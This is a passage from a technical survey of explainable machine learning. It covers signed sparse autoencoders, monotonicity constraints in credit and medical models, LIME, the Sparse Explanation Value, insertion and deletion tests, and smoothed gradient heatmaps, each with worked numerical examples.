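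Wieciech and colleagues built a different signed SAE and tested whether it could match a nonnegative one of twice the width. Their design extends the gated SAE, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Each feature ignores signals in a dead zone around zero, and a stronger signal adds a positive or negative multiple of the same direction.

They trained it on three kinds of activations from each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active features per token, the variance explained by the half-width signed SAE ranged from 0.8 percentage points below that of the full-width gated SAE to 2.2 points above it. The signed SAE also had far fewer dead features (dictionary entries that never activate).

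The dead features make the comparison less impressive. On the outputs of one of SmolLM3-3B's layers, at roughly this sparsity, 83% of the wide dictionary's 32,768 features were dead. That left about 5,600 in use, compared with nearly all 16,384 in the signed dictionary. When Wieciech and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, the signed ones explained 1.3 and 1.7 points more variance at two of the six sites. At the other four, they explained about the same amount or up to 0.8 points less.

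Wieciech and colleagues tested whether signed features mostly capture opposites. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two ends of a feature. One signed feature in Pythia-1B, for example, responded to "Parent Revolution" at one end and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other. Judges could also rarely name an opposition between nearly opposite pairs in the nonnegative SAE.

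Sharing a direction between unrelated concepts loses information in principle. For two equally common concepts that never occur together and whose directions have cosine $c\le0$, the best shared direction loses a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their squared size. Exact opposites ($c=-1$) lose nothing, while unrelated concepts at right angles ($c=0$) lose half. That loss may still be worthwhile when the dictionary has limited space. The signed features were nevertheless useful for control, because changing a single one moved the language model in opposite directions, which pairs of "opposite" nonnegative features failed to do.

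### Does readability require nonnegativity?

None of these studies changes only the sign constraint and then asks people to read the results. Of the experiments with human readers, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest, but PCA and NMF differ in more than sign. PCA also requires its vectors to be perpendicular and normally gives every image some amount of every concept. In Fel and colleagues' measurements on ResNet50, 44% of NMF's amounts were exactly zero, compared with 95% for k-means and none for PCA. People may have done better with NMF and k-means because fewer concepts were mixed together in each image. A fair test would compare NMF with an equally sparse signed method and show readers both ends of every signed concept.

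Until someone runs that test, the audit of signed features is the best guide for SAEs. A signed feature whose two ends are unrelated needs two labels, and a reader has to check the sign to know which one applies. Two nonnegative features present the same information more plainly, but they require a larger dictionary. For a real pair of opposites, such as day and night, one signed axis is shorter and shows a relationship that separate features don't. Nonnegativity is a sensible default for naming the contents of activations, but signed explanations can also be readable.

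The case for allowing only nonnegative contributions is weaker when the explanation concerns a decision. Models use evidence both for and against an outcome, and a nonnegative explanation has to omit one side. For the refused loan with attributions of −0.7 for debts and +0.2 for income, a nonnegative list of reasons to grant the loan would mention only income. A list of reasons to refuse it would include the debts but omit the income that counted in the applicant's favor.

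## Monotone explanations, in which more of a factor never reverses its effect

Unlike a nonnegative list of reasons, a monotone explanation can include factors that count against an outcome, but each factor's effect must always have the same direction. If more debt raises one applicant's predicted risk of default, it must not lower the risk at any other level of debt or for any other applicant.

A model $f$ is monotonically increasing in a factor $x_i$ if

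$$f(x_1,\dots,x_i+c,\dots,x_n)\;\ge\;f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)\qquad\text{for every }c>0$$

whatever the values of the other factors. For a decreasing factor the inequality points the other way. The output may stay flat over part of the range.

### Reading one factor without the others

*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) argues that complex models are hard to read because their factors interact. In a linear model such as $3x_1+2x_2$, raising $x_1$ always raises the output. In $x_1(x_2-5)$, raising $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is above 5 and lowers it when $x_2$ is below 5, so someone who doesn't know $x_2$ can't tell the direction of the effect. Monotonicity rules out such reversals, which lets a reader think about one factor at a time.

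A monotone explanation lets a reader tell the direction of a factor's effect without knowing the values of the other factors, but the size of the effect can still depend on them. For example, when neither factor is below zero, the output of the model $x_1x_2$ never falls as either factor rises. Yet one more unit of $x_1$ adds 100 to the output when $x_2$ is 100 and nothing when $x_2$ is 0.

MonoNet is a neural network that is monotone by construction. From a chosen layer onward, it uses only positive weights and functions that never fall, so the output can only rise with that layer's features. Extra scaling factors, which may be negative, allow each feature to push the output up or down. But the network learns these features itself, so people have to work out what they mean. In a test on adults' incomes, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found that most of the people who scored highest on one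 such feature were women who had never married, while most of those who scored lowest were married men.

Monotonicity in learned features doesn't by itself make a network readable. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez point out that the last layer of an ordinary network is already monotone in the features it receives, yet ordinary networks aren't readable. Their argument for monotonicity is more convincing for factors that people already understand, such as debts and missed payments.

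### Why lenders want it

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

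The applicant therefore has to guess the direction of the effect. If predicted risk falls steadily with years at the same address, the natural guess is right. But if the model penalizes both very short and very long stays, someone who has lived in one place for thirty years will probably misunderstand the notice.

Using a complex model doesn't remove the duty to give reasons, as the CFPB stated explicitly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

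Lenders also have fairness reasons to want monotonicity. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, argues that one more overdue balance should lower a person's credit score if nothing else changes. A model that breaks this rule scores someone with a worse record higher, and it could reward a borrower for missing another payment. Chen applies the same reasoning to pairs of factors, arguing that a payment more than two months late should always count more against a borrower than one that is between one and two months late.

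### A monotone fit to four levels of debt

Suppose an unconstrained model gives the risks in the first row below, and each level of debt has the same number of applicants. The risk for people without debt might be high because many of them have no credit history.

| | No debt | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's risk | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best increasing fit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

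An analyst who expects risk to rise with debt fits the closest curve that never falls, a procedure called isotonic regression. The model's predicted risk drops between the first two debt levels, so the curve gives both levels their average, 0.20. The remaining values never fall below that, so they stay the same.

The two errors of 0.10 give a total squared error of 0.02. The squared deviations of the model's risks from their mean of 0.25 add up to 0.05, so the variance explained is $1-0.02/0.05=0.6$.

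The score of 60% doesn't tell a reader where the explanation is wrong. All the error is in the first two levels, where the explanation replaces the dip with a flat line. The reader will conclude that a small debt makes no difference, although the model gives people without debt three times the risk of people with a small debt. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.25, it refuses applicants without debt, while the explanation implies that it accepts them.

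The second row could also come from a monotone model. If the lender trains a model under the constraint and it predicts 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, the curve describes that model exactly, and applicants without debt get their loans. If 30% of those applicants actually default, the model is wrong and the lender will underestimate its losses, but it will find out as the loans come due. Repayment records don't reveal the error in a monotone explanation of an unconstrained model, so someone has to compare the explanation with the model to find it.

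### What monotone models cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much performance credit models lose under monotonicity constraints on five public datasets. The models use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Koklev trained them with and without constraints in three software libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), using the same data and the same search over settings. Koklev constrained only the features whose direction of effect seemed clear from economic reasoning and earlier research.

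The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev reports the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC, so a loss of 2.9% would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.777. The table also shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so a higher score means worse predictions.

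| Dataset | Cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC across libraries | Average rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | about 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | about 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.0% |

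On the two largest datasets, the loss was typically under 0.2%. The negative figure for German Credit means one constrained model did slightly better than its unconstrained counterpart, but with only 300 test cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The results for the Polish companies show that a small loss of AUC can accompany a larger loss on another measure. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt. The constrained models lost between 13.6% and 16.4% on the area under the precision–recall curve, which concentrates on how well a model picks out such rare cases.

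Koklev suggests that constraints reduce AUC only slightly when data are plentiful, and much more when they cover many features of a medium-sized dataset. Five datasets are too few to separate these influences, especially as the two largest also have the fewest features. A large dataset doesn't by itself keep the loss small. Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint pointing the wrong way, and AUC fell by 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit and 9.7% on Lending Club. The average loss over the five datasets was 8.6%, compared with 0.9% when the constraints pointed the right way. The original constraints reduced AUC so little on the large datasets because their directions agreed with the data.

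On the Polish data, imposing the wrong directions reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing the supposedly right ones. Perhaps neither direction suits many of the 41 financial ratios. On the Taiwanese data, Koklev's plots show the constraints removing what he calls spurious dips in the effect of late repayment. But the constrained models were measurably worse on new cases with all three libraries, so at least some of the patterns the constraints removed were real.

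A small average loss can also hide changes for individual borrowers. Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, compared XGBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints on Lending Club loans and found that the constraints pushed individual estimates toward the mean. Estimates also move toward the mean overall in the debt example, where replacing 0.30 and 0.10 with their average reduces the total spread from 0.05 to 0.03.

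The estimated risk of people who later defaulted fell more than that of people who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model performed worse. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. That is plausible for applicants whose estimates fall. But moving estimates toward the mean raises them for the safest applicants, who could pay more if the lender sets interest rates by risk.

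### Monotone curves for an existing model

A developer can also impose monotonicity after training. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (Ravina, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model that adds up one curve per feature. These curves come from large collections of decision trees and can be very jagged. The method replaces each curve with a few straight segments that fit into a line or two of code.

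The method makes a curve rise by requiring each step in height from one corner to the next to be zero or more, so the curve is a starting value plus the sum of these steps. The software can choose the direction itself by fitting both a rising and a falling curve and keeping the one with the smaller error. For the four levels of debt, it would choose rising, since the best falling curve explains only 7% of the variance.

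Ravina and colleagues compared five-segment curves with and without the constraint on four tasks.

| Task | Measure | Unconstrained curves | Monotone curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | AUC, higher is better | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Predicting credit risk scores (FICO) | Typical error, lower is better | 3.494 | 3.693 |
| Ranking web search results | Ranking quality, higher is better | 0.441 | 0.437 |
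| Ranking items in the Chrome Web Store | Ranking quality, higher is better | 0.454 | 0.452 |

The constraint made no difference on the first task and raised the error on credit scores by almost 6%. This test was harsher than Koklev's because it applied the constraint to all numerical features, including any without an obvious direction.

Ravina and colleagues argue that a monotone curve may be preferable even if it is less accurate, for example for the number of months since an applicant's last late payment. They intend the curves to replace the original model, in which case the curves are themselves a monotone model and describe its predictions exactly. If the lender kept using the original model but showed people the monotone curves, those curves would misdescribe the model in use. The 6% would then be a useful sign that the original curves contain reversals, which the analyst should look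 for before showing anyone the monotone ones.

### Wrong-way effects

One such reversal appeared in a neural network trained on 9,861 credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company. FICO had encouraged participants in a 2018 competition to make their models monotone in 16 features. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained a network without that constraint and fitted a surrogate to it with one freely shaped curve per feature. The curves for 15 of the 16 features ran in the expected direction, but the curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account rose when it should have fallen.

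Three other explanation methods showed the same rise. Tan and colleagues then checked the network directly by setting this feature to a range of values for every applicant and recording the predictions. The prediction increased with the feature for 70% of applicants. The rising curve describes the typical applicant but not the other 30%, because an average curve can be monotone even if the model is not.

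A surrogate that was only allowed to fall would have hidden the problem. When the true curve rises, the closest fit that never rises is a flat line, so a reader would have concluded that the feature didn't matter. The curves for other features might also have captured part of its effect and kept the fidelity score high. A surrogate that could go in either direction, like the curves of Ravina and colleagues, would have shown the rise.

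Tan and colleagues did not establish whether the network or the expectation was wrong, but in a well-known medical case, researchers could trace the cause of such a disagreement. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

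The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules and had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma. The team could have corrected that pattern, but nobody could tell what others like it the networks contained. So the team chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can inspect and change.

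Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. A doctor can delete such a term or redraw it, for example so that asthma raises the risk.

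If the developers had instead required from the start that asthma never lower the risk, the asthma term would probably have been zero. Zero is safer than a negative term, but still too low, because people with asthma face a much higher risk without hospital care. The developers might also never have discovered that treatment had distorted the data, and so would have had less reason to question the terms for lung disease and chest pain. Related features, such as wheezing, could still have carried some of the asthma effect.

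Constraining only the explanation would have been worse, because doctors would have seen a chart on which asthma made no difference while the model still lowered its risk estimates for patients with asthma. To find errors of this kind, people need an explanation that can show an effect in the wrong direction. The developers can then decide whether to constrain the model.

### Justified reversals

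Some factors do reverse their effect. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk of death is high for patients with a very slow heartbeat and for those with a very fast one, so a monotone curve would misrepresent one of these groups. Koklev recommends leaving age unconstrained in credit models unless the data support a single direction, because the effect of age is often U-shaped.

Even income may not have a monotone effect on credit risk. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, accept that a higher income usually makes a borrower safer. But exceptionally high incomes may come with unstable self-employment or irregular cash flow, and a lender could then be right to estimate a higher risk.

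Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what a refused applicant can prove when an explanation shows a factor working in the wrong direction. Suppose LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's behavior near one input, shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. They prove that, even if the applicant is right that a larger loan should lower those chances, the applicant can conclude only that some of the model's probabilities near that input are wrong. Even this conclusion requires the formula's average squared error to be smaller than the variance that the formula attributes to the loan amount.

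A model can estimate a probability incorrectly and still lead to the right decision. If the true risk is 0.40 and the model estimates 0.35, a lender with a limit of 0.25 should refuse the loan either way. Most models also make errors somewhere near any given applicant. A wrong-way effect is therefore a good reason to investigate a model but a weak reason to overturn a particular refusal, and it is a reason for neither if the intuition about the effect's direction is wrong.

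### Monotonicity in lists of attributions

Attributions raise a further difficulty, because a monotone model can have attributions that are not monotone. Chen gives the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2}$$

which rises with both factors when they are positive. Let $x_2=1$. As $x_1$ goes from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Integrated Gradients, a common method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input (here zero for both factors), gives $x_1$ a score of 0.25 before the change and about 0.19 after it. Someone who compared the two explanations might conclude that the increase in $x_1$ had hurt. Baseline Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over the different orders in which one could add the factors, rise from 0.25 to 0.375. Chen proves that baseline Shapley values always respect this kind of monotonicity.

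Many explanations rank the inputs from most to least important, for example as a heat map over the pixels of an image. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, argue that any such ranking already assumes a kind of monotonicity, one that concerns the list of factors instead of their values. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that best preserves the model's output when the analyst masks all the others. A single ranking can be right for every length of list only if

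$$T_n^*\subset T_{n+1}^*$$

so that the best list of two contains the best list of one, and so on. Methods that treat the output as a sum of separate scores imply this property, because the best list of any length is then simply the features with the highest scores.

Real models can easily break the rule. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a missed payment, high debt and low income. Its confidence in the refusal is 0.6 given only the missed payment, and 0.3 given only the debt or only the income. The missed payment with either of the others gives 0.7. Debt and income together give 0.9, because the debt is alarming mainly in relation to the income, and all three give 1. The best single reason is the missed payment, but the best pair is debt and income, so no ranking of the three reasons can represent both facts. Each extra reason still raises the model's confidence, which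 shows that a model can be monotone in every factor and break the rule.

Møller and colleagues call the assumption "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. Their own method doesn't require it. The method looks for the ranking that does best on average over all lengths of list, though that ranking may not be the best at every length. In the lending example, the best ranking puts the missed payment first and has an average confidence of about 0.77, compared with 0.73 for a ranking that starts with debt and income. The top two reasons in the better ranking support the refusal with a confidence of 0.7, although another pair supports it at 0.9. The alternative is a separate list for each length, but then the applicant would see "missed payment" as the single most important reason and not find it on the list of two.

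## Short lists of reasons for a single prediction

A model may use hundreds of factors to refuse a loan, but the applicant will probably read only a few reasons. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) justifies short lists with psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five that interact. Limiting a list to $K$ items is a sparsity constraint. How much it reduces faithfulness depends partly on whether the analyst drops the other factors before or after calculating the scores.

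### How LIME makes a short list

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME first describes the input in units a person can recognize, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each unit is either present or absent, so LIME has to convert a number such as income into a category.

LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the input. Each copy keeps a random selection of the units, and the size of the selection is random too. LIME runs the model on every copy, records the output, and gives the copy a weight of

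$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$. Copies close to the original therefore count most, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last step is to fit a linear formula $g$ to the recorded outputs:

$$\min_g\;\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to at most }K\text{ nonzero coefficients}$$

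LIME applies the limit only at this step. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so it selects the words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty on large coefficients pushes many of them to zero. It then discards the lasso's coefficients and fits new ones to the selected words by least squares. All other words get a coefficient of zero, and the new fit can assign some of their effect to the selected words.

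Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words to classify any product review. With explanations limited to ten words ($K=10$), LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used, on average. This shows that the search works when the complete list fits within the limit, but the test didn't include models that need a longer list.

An incomplete list can still reveal a serious fault, although an equally short list with no bad reasons doesn't show that a model is sound. One classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one message included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

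### Twenty words, two on the list

Suppose a spam filter adds up the contributions of 20 words in an email. Two words contribute 1.0 each and the other eighteen contribute 0.2 each, for a total of 5.6.

An analyst who calculates all the contributions and displays the two largest will correctly show 1.0 and 1.0, which leaves a remainder of 3.6.

LIME can give a different answer. For simplicity, assume that each copy is equally likely to keep any number of words from 0 to 20, that all copies have the same weight, and that the formula includes a constant. A copy that keeps one word then tends to keep more of the others, so the presence of any two words has a correlation of 1/3. When LIME fits a formula with only the two strongest words, each omitted word adds a quarter of its contribution to each displayed coefficient. Together the omitted words add $18\times0.2/4=0.9$, so the list shows 1.9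 for each of the two words.

The formula explains 78% of the variance in the filter's scores, a respectable fidelity score, even though both coefficients are almost twice the true contributions. The size of this distortion depends on how LIME samples and weights the copies. If each word were kept or removed independently, the coefficients would stay at 1.0 and the constant would absorb the average effect of the other words.

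Even with the correct contributions, two reasonable measures of how much the list captures give different results. The two words make up $2.0/5.6=36\%$ of the email's score but $2.0/2.72=74\%$ of the sum of the squared contributions. The second figure is also the share of the variance in scores that the two words explain across emails in which all 20 words occur independently and equally often. In such emails, some of the small contributions are usually present and others absent, so their total varies little, whereas in this email all eighteen are present. The 36% is more relevant to explaining why the filter blocked this email, and the 74% to predicting its scores for many emails.

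### Matching the model at the explained input

In the same example, LIME's formula has a constant of 0.9 and gives the email a score of $0.9+1.9+1.9=4.7$, while the filter gives it 5.6. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME systematically failed to match the model's output at the input it was explaining. They require their own linear explanations to match the output there, using at most $k$ factors and no constant.

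A list can meet this requirement and still overstate the reasons it includes. For the spam filter, the two words would have to split the whole 5.6, so each would get 2.8, nearly three times its real contribution.

Koriche and colleagues also discuss lists of conditions without weights. The error of such a list is the share of cases that meet its conditions but get a different decision. In their invented loan example, it takes six conditions to guarantee an approval. Of the applicants who meet two of these conditions, on income and on debt relative to income, 98% are approved. The reader learns both the two conditions and their 2% error rate. Like the consistency score of Dasgupta and colleagues, the 98% applies only to the population in which it was measured.

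Even if a correct short list exists, a method that only runs the model on altered inputs may not find it. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 patches of a photograph out of 50, so identifying the right list takes 21 bits of information. With 200 smaller patches it takes 31 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, prove that each run of the model supplies limited information, so no method can reliably identify the list from too few runs. Dividing a photograph more finely can therefore make its explanation less reliable. Their standard is strict, since one wrong patch makes the whole list wrong, and they treat the model's departures from a linear formula as random noise. But they also found that the lasso could fail even with enough runs for an ideal method to succeed.

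### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers can test how many features a list needs by adding or removing features one at a time and measuring the model's output. An insertion test starts with every feature masked, for example by blurring a photograph, and restores the features from most to least important. A deletion test starts with the complete input and masks the most important features first. If the ranking is good, the output rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion. The usual score for each test is the area under the curve of output against number of features, which averages the output over all list lengths.

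For the spam filter, the insertion curve reaches 2.0 after two words and then rises by 0.2 with each additional word. It takes six words to reach half the score and 18 to reach 90%. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure called effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps faithfulness acceptable. For this filter it could be 6 or 18, depending on whether half the score is acceptable or 90% is required. They also report a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve from the most faithful to the simplest. Here, that would show no natural stopping point after the second word.

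Insertion and deletion can require lists of different lengths. Suppose a filter blocks every email that contains "prize" or "lottery", and an email contains both. Inserting either word on its own is enough to get the email blocked, but the sender has to delete both to get it through.

Even with a good ranking of the pixels in a photograph, many have to be removed before a network changes its answer. Møller and colleagues measured what share of an image's pixels they had to set to zero to cause that change. On ResNet50, the average was 17% with their own ranking method and 31% with Integrated Gradients. On ConvNeXt, the averages were 21% and 53%, respectively. Each comparison used the same network, so the difference comes from the rankings, and a better ranking might require fewer pixels than either.

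Scores also depend on how pixels are masked. Møller and colleagues scored rankings on ConvNeXt by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Their method scored 0.47 when they replaced pixels with zeros and 0.26 when they blurred them, though it still scored higher than the two methods they compared it with. Masked photographs also look different from those in training, so a network may be reacting to the black patches as well as to the missing information.

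### The Sparse Explanation Value

The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) counts how few features have to change for the model to reach a different decision. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, a paper from Cynthia Rudin's research group at Duke University. They compare a case $x$, for which the model's decision is 1, with a reference $r$, for which it is 0. The reference is a typical case, usually with the average value of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. There are two versions of the count:

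$$\text{SEV}^-=\min\{|S|: f(x\text{ with the features in }S\text{ set as in }r)=0\}$$

$$\text{SEV}^+=\min\{|S|: f(r\text{ with the features in }S\text{ set as in }x)=1\}$$

SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that must be set to their reference values to reverse the decision, much like an ideal deletion test. SEV⁺, like an insertion test, counts the features that are enough to produce the decision in an otherwise typical case.

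In Sun and colleagues' example, a model rates an applicant as high-risk if the loan is large or if the applicant both rents and has no degree. One high-risk applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and finished only high school. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Giving the reference the applicant's large loan is enough to make it high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. To stop being high-risk, the applicant would need a smaller loan and a change in either housing or education, so SEV⁻ is 2.

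A search finds these numbers by changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on until the decision changes. With 23 features, trying all sets of up to four takes at most 10,902 runs of the model. The search runs the model itself, so there is no surrogate to misrepresent it. If the search finds that two changes reverse the decision, the model has already made the opposite decision on that altered case.

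This exactness comes from the narrower scope of SEV, which describes how the decision could change but not how much each word contributed. Suppose the spam filter blocks emails that score above 5, and a word's reference value is "absent". Removing either of the strong words lowers the score to 4.6, so SEV⁻ is 1. If the filter instead blocks emails that score above 1.5, both strong words and eleven weak ones have to be removed, so SEV⁻ is 13, even though each word's contribution is the same as before.

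Sun and colleagues calculated average SEVs on six datasets. These are the results for logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.27 | 1.18 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 7 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 14 | 4.27 | 1.16 |
| German Credit | Risk of default | 20 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
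| FICO | Serious late payment | 23 | 1.28 | 2.76 |
| Diabetes | Return to hospital | 33 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

Most of these numbers are low, which supports Sun and colleagues' claim that a model can use many features and still have short explanations for its decisions. The lists were sometimes longer for more complex models. With gradient-boosted trees, SEV⁺ rose to 5.26 on MIMIC-III and SEV⁻ to 3.58 on FICO.

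The two versions differ most on MIMIC-III and FICO, probably because of where the reference lies. If a typical borrower is only just acceptable, one bad value is enough for a refusal, but a borrower with many bad values must fix several to be accepted. If a typical patient is far from a prediction of death and most patients with that prediction are only just past the threshold, it takes several bad values to produce the prediction, but changing one is enough to reverse it.

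Sun and colleagues also reset features in order of their LIME or SHAP scores (SHAP estimates Shapley values). For a COMPAS model with seven features, they had to reset about half of the features on average before the prediction changed, while SEV⁻ averaged 1.13. SEV⁻ is by definition the smallest number of resets that changes the prediction, so it could not have been higher, but the gap shows that resetting the highest-scoring features first is often not the quickest way to change the prediction.

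Sun and colleagues also compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, a program that looks for altered versions of a case that get a different prediction. For one defendant, DiCE raised the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, and the model's prediction changed from reoffending to not reoffending. Sun and colleagues call this explanation nonsensical. But the model does make that prediction, and anyone checking the model should know that more juvenile crimes can change its prediction in the wrong direction. SEV⁻ instead lowered the number of prior crimes from 2 to 1. That is a more sensible reason to give the defendant, but a method that only moves features toward typical values can easily miss effects like the one DiCE found.

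Some predictions can't be explained by any list of acceptable reasons. When Sun and colleagues ruled out age and sex as reasons in a linear COMPAS model, 34% of the predictions stayed the same after they reset every other feature. They warn that leaving out such features can hide a model's biases.

A limit on the number of changes can also make advice fail for people who need to make several. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) describes a program that tells groups of people what to change to get a different decision. On the Adult data, lowering the limit from three changes to two raised the penalty for unsuccessful advice from 0.17 to 0.44, because the groups that were harder to help needed more changes at once.

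### Choosing the reference

SEV⁻ depends heavily on the reference. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) moved the reference closer to the decision boundary on the FICO data. With the same models and applicants, the average SEV⁻ rose from 2.76 to 4.95 for one logistic regression and from 2.46 to 4.57 for another.

A distant reference gives shorter lists but can lead to absurd advice. A 21-year-old with three years of credit history might learn that 15 years would have been enough, which would require credit since the age of six. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the accepted cases into clusters and compare each applicant with the center of the nearest one. This sometimes lengthens the list, but the suggested changes are usually smaller.

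They also propose shifting the reference slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the list shorter. For one FICO applicant, this cut the number of changes from three to two. The shorter list is just as true, but it partly depends on the analyst's choice. An SEV should therefore come with its reference, and analysts should set the rule for choosing references before they see how long the lists are.

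### Smoothed heatmaps

For photographs, explanations usually show attributions as a heatmap over the pixels. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, or how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradient heatmaps often look grainy, so many methods smooth them. Like a short list, smoothing makes an explanation easier to read by removing detail, though it doesn't limit the number of pixels shown.

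SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image many times and averages the gradients:

$$e(x)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

This average, the smoothed map, is the exact gradient of a blurred surrogate model, whose output for each image is the average of $f$ over noisy versions of that image.

The single-input model $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$ has a gradient of 11 at $x=0$, which enough smoothing reduces to about 1. The original gradient is accurate for a tiny step, since raising $x$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the output by about 0.011. But raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by only 0.47, which is close to the 0.5 implied by the smoothed gradient and far from the 5.5 implied by the original.

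Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure both the graininess of a heatmap and the effect of smoothing. Their measure of graininess is the expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation at spatial frequency $\omega$. Fine grain has a high frequency. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the model and the surrogate, added up over the data. Most smoothing methods never write their surrogate down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap by how much EF differs between the plain gradient and the smoothed map.

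They compared an ordinary ReLU network with one trained using a smooth curve instead. GradCAM, in the table, is a popular method that builds coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | EF, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | EF, smooth network | Gap, smooth network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
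| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad and GradCAM made the ReLU network's maps less grainy but introduced a gap between the maps and the model. The smooth network's plain gradient was less grainy than either of those maps and had no such gap, because the model itself was simplified.

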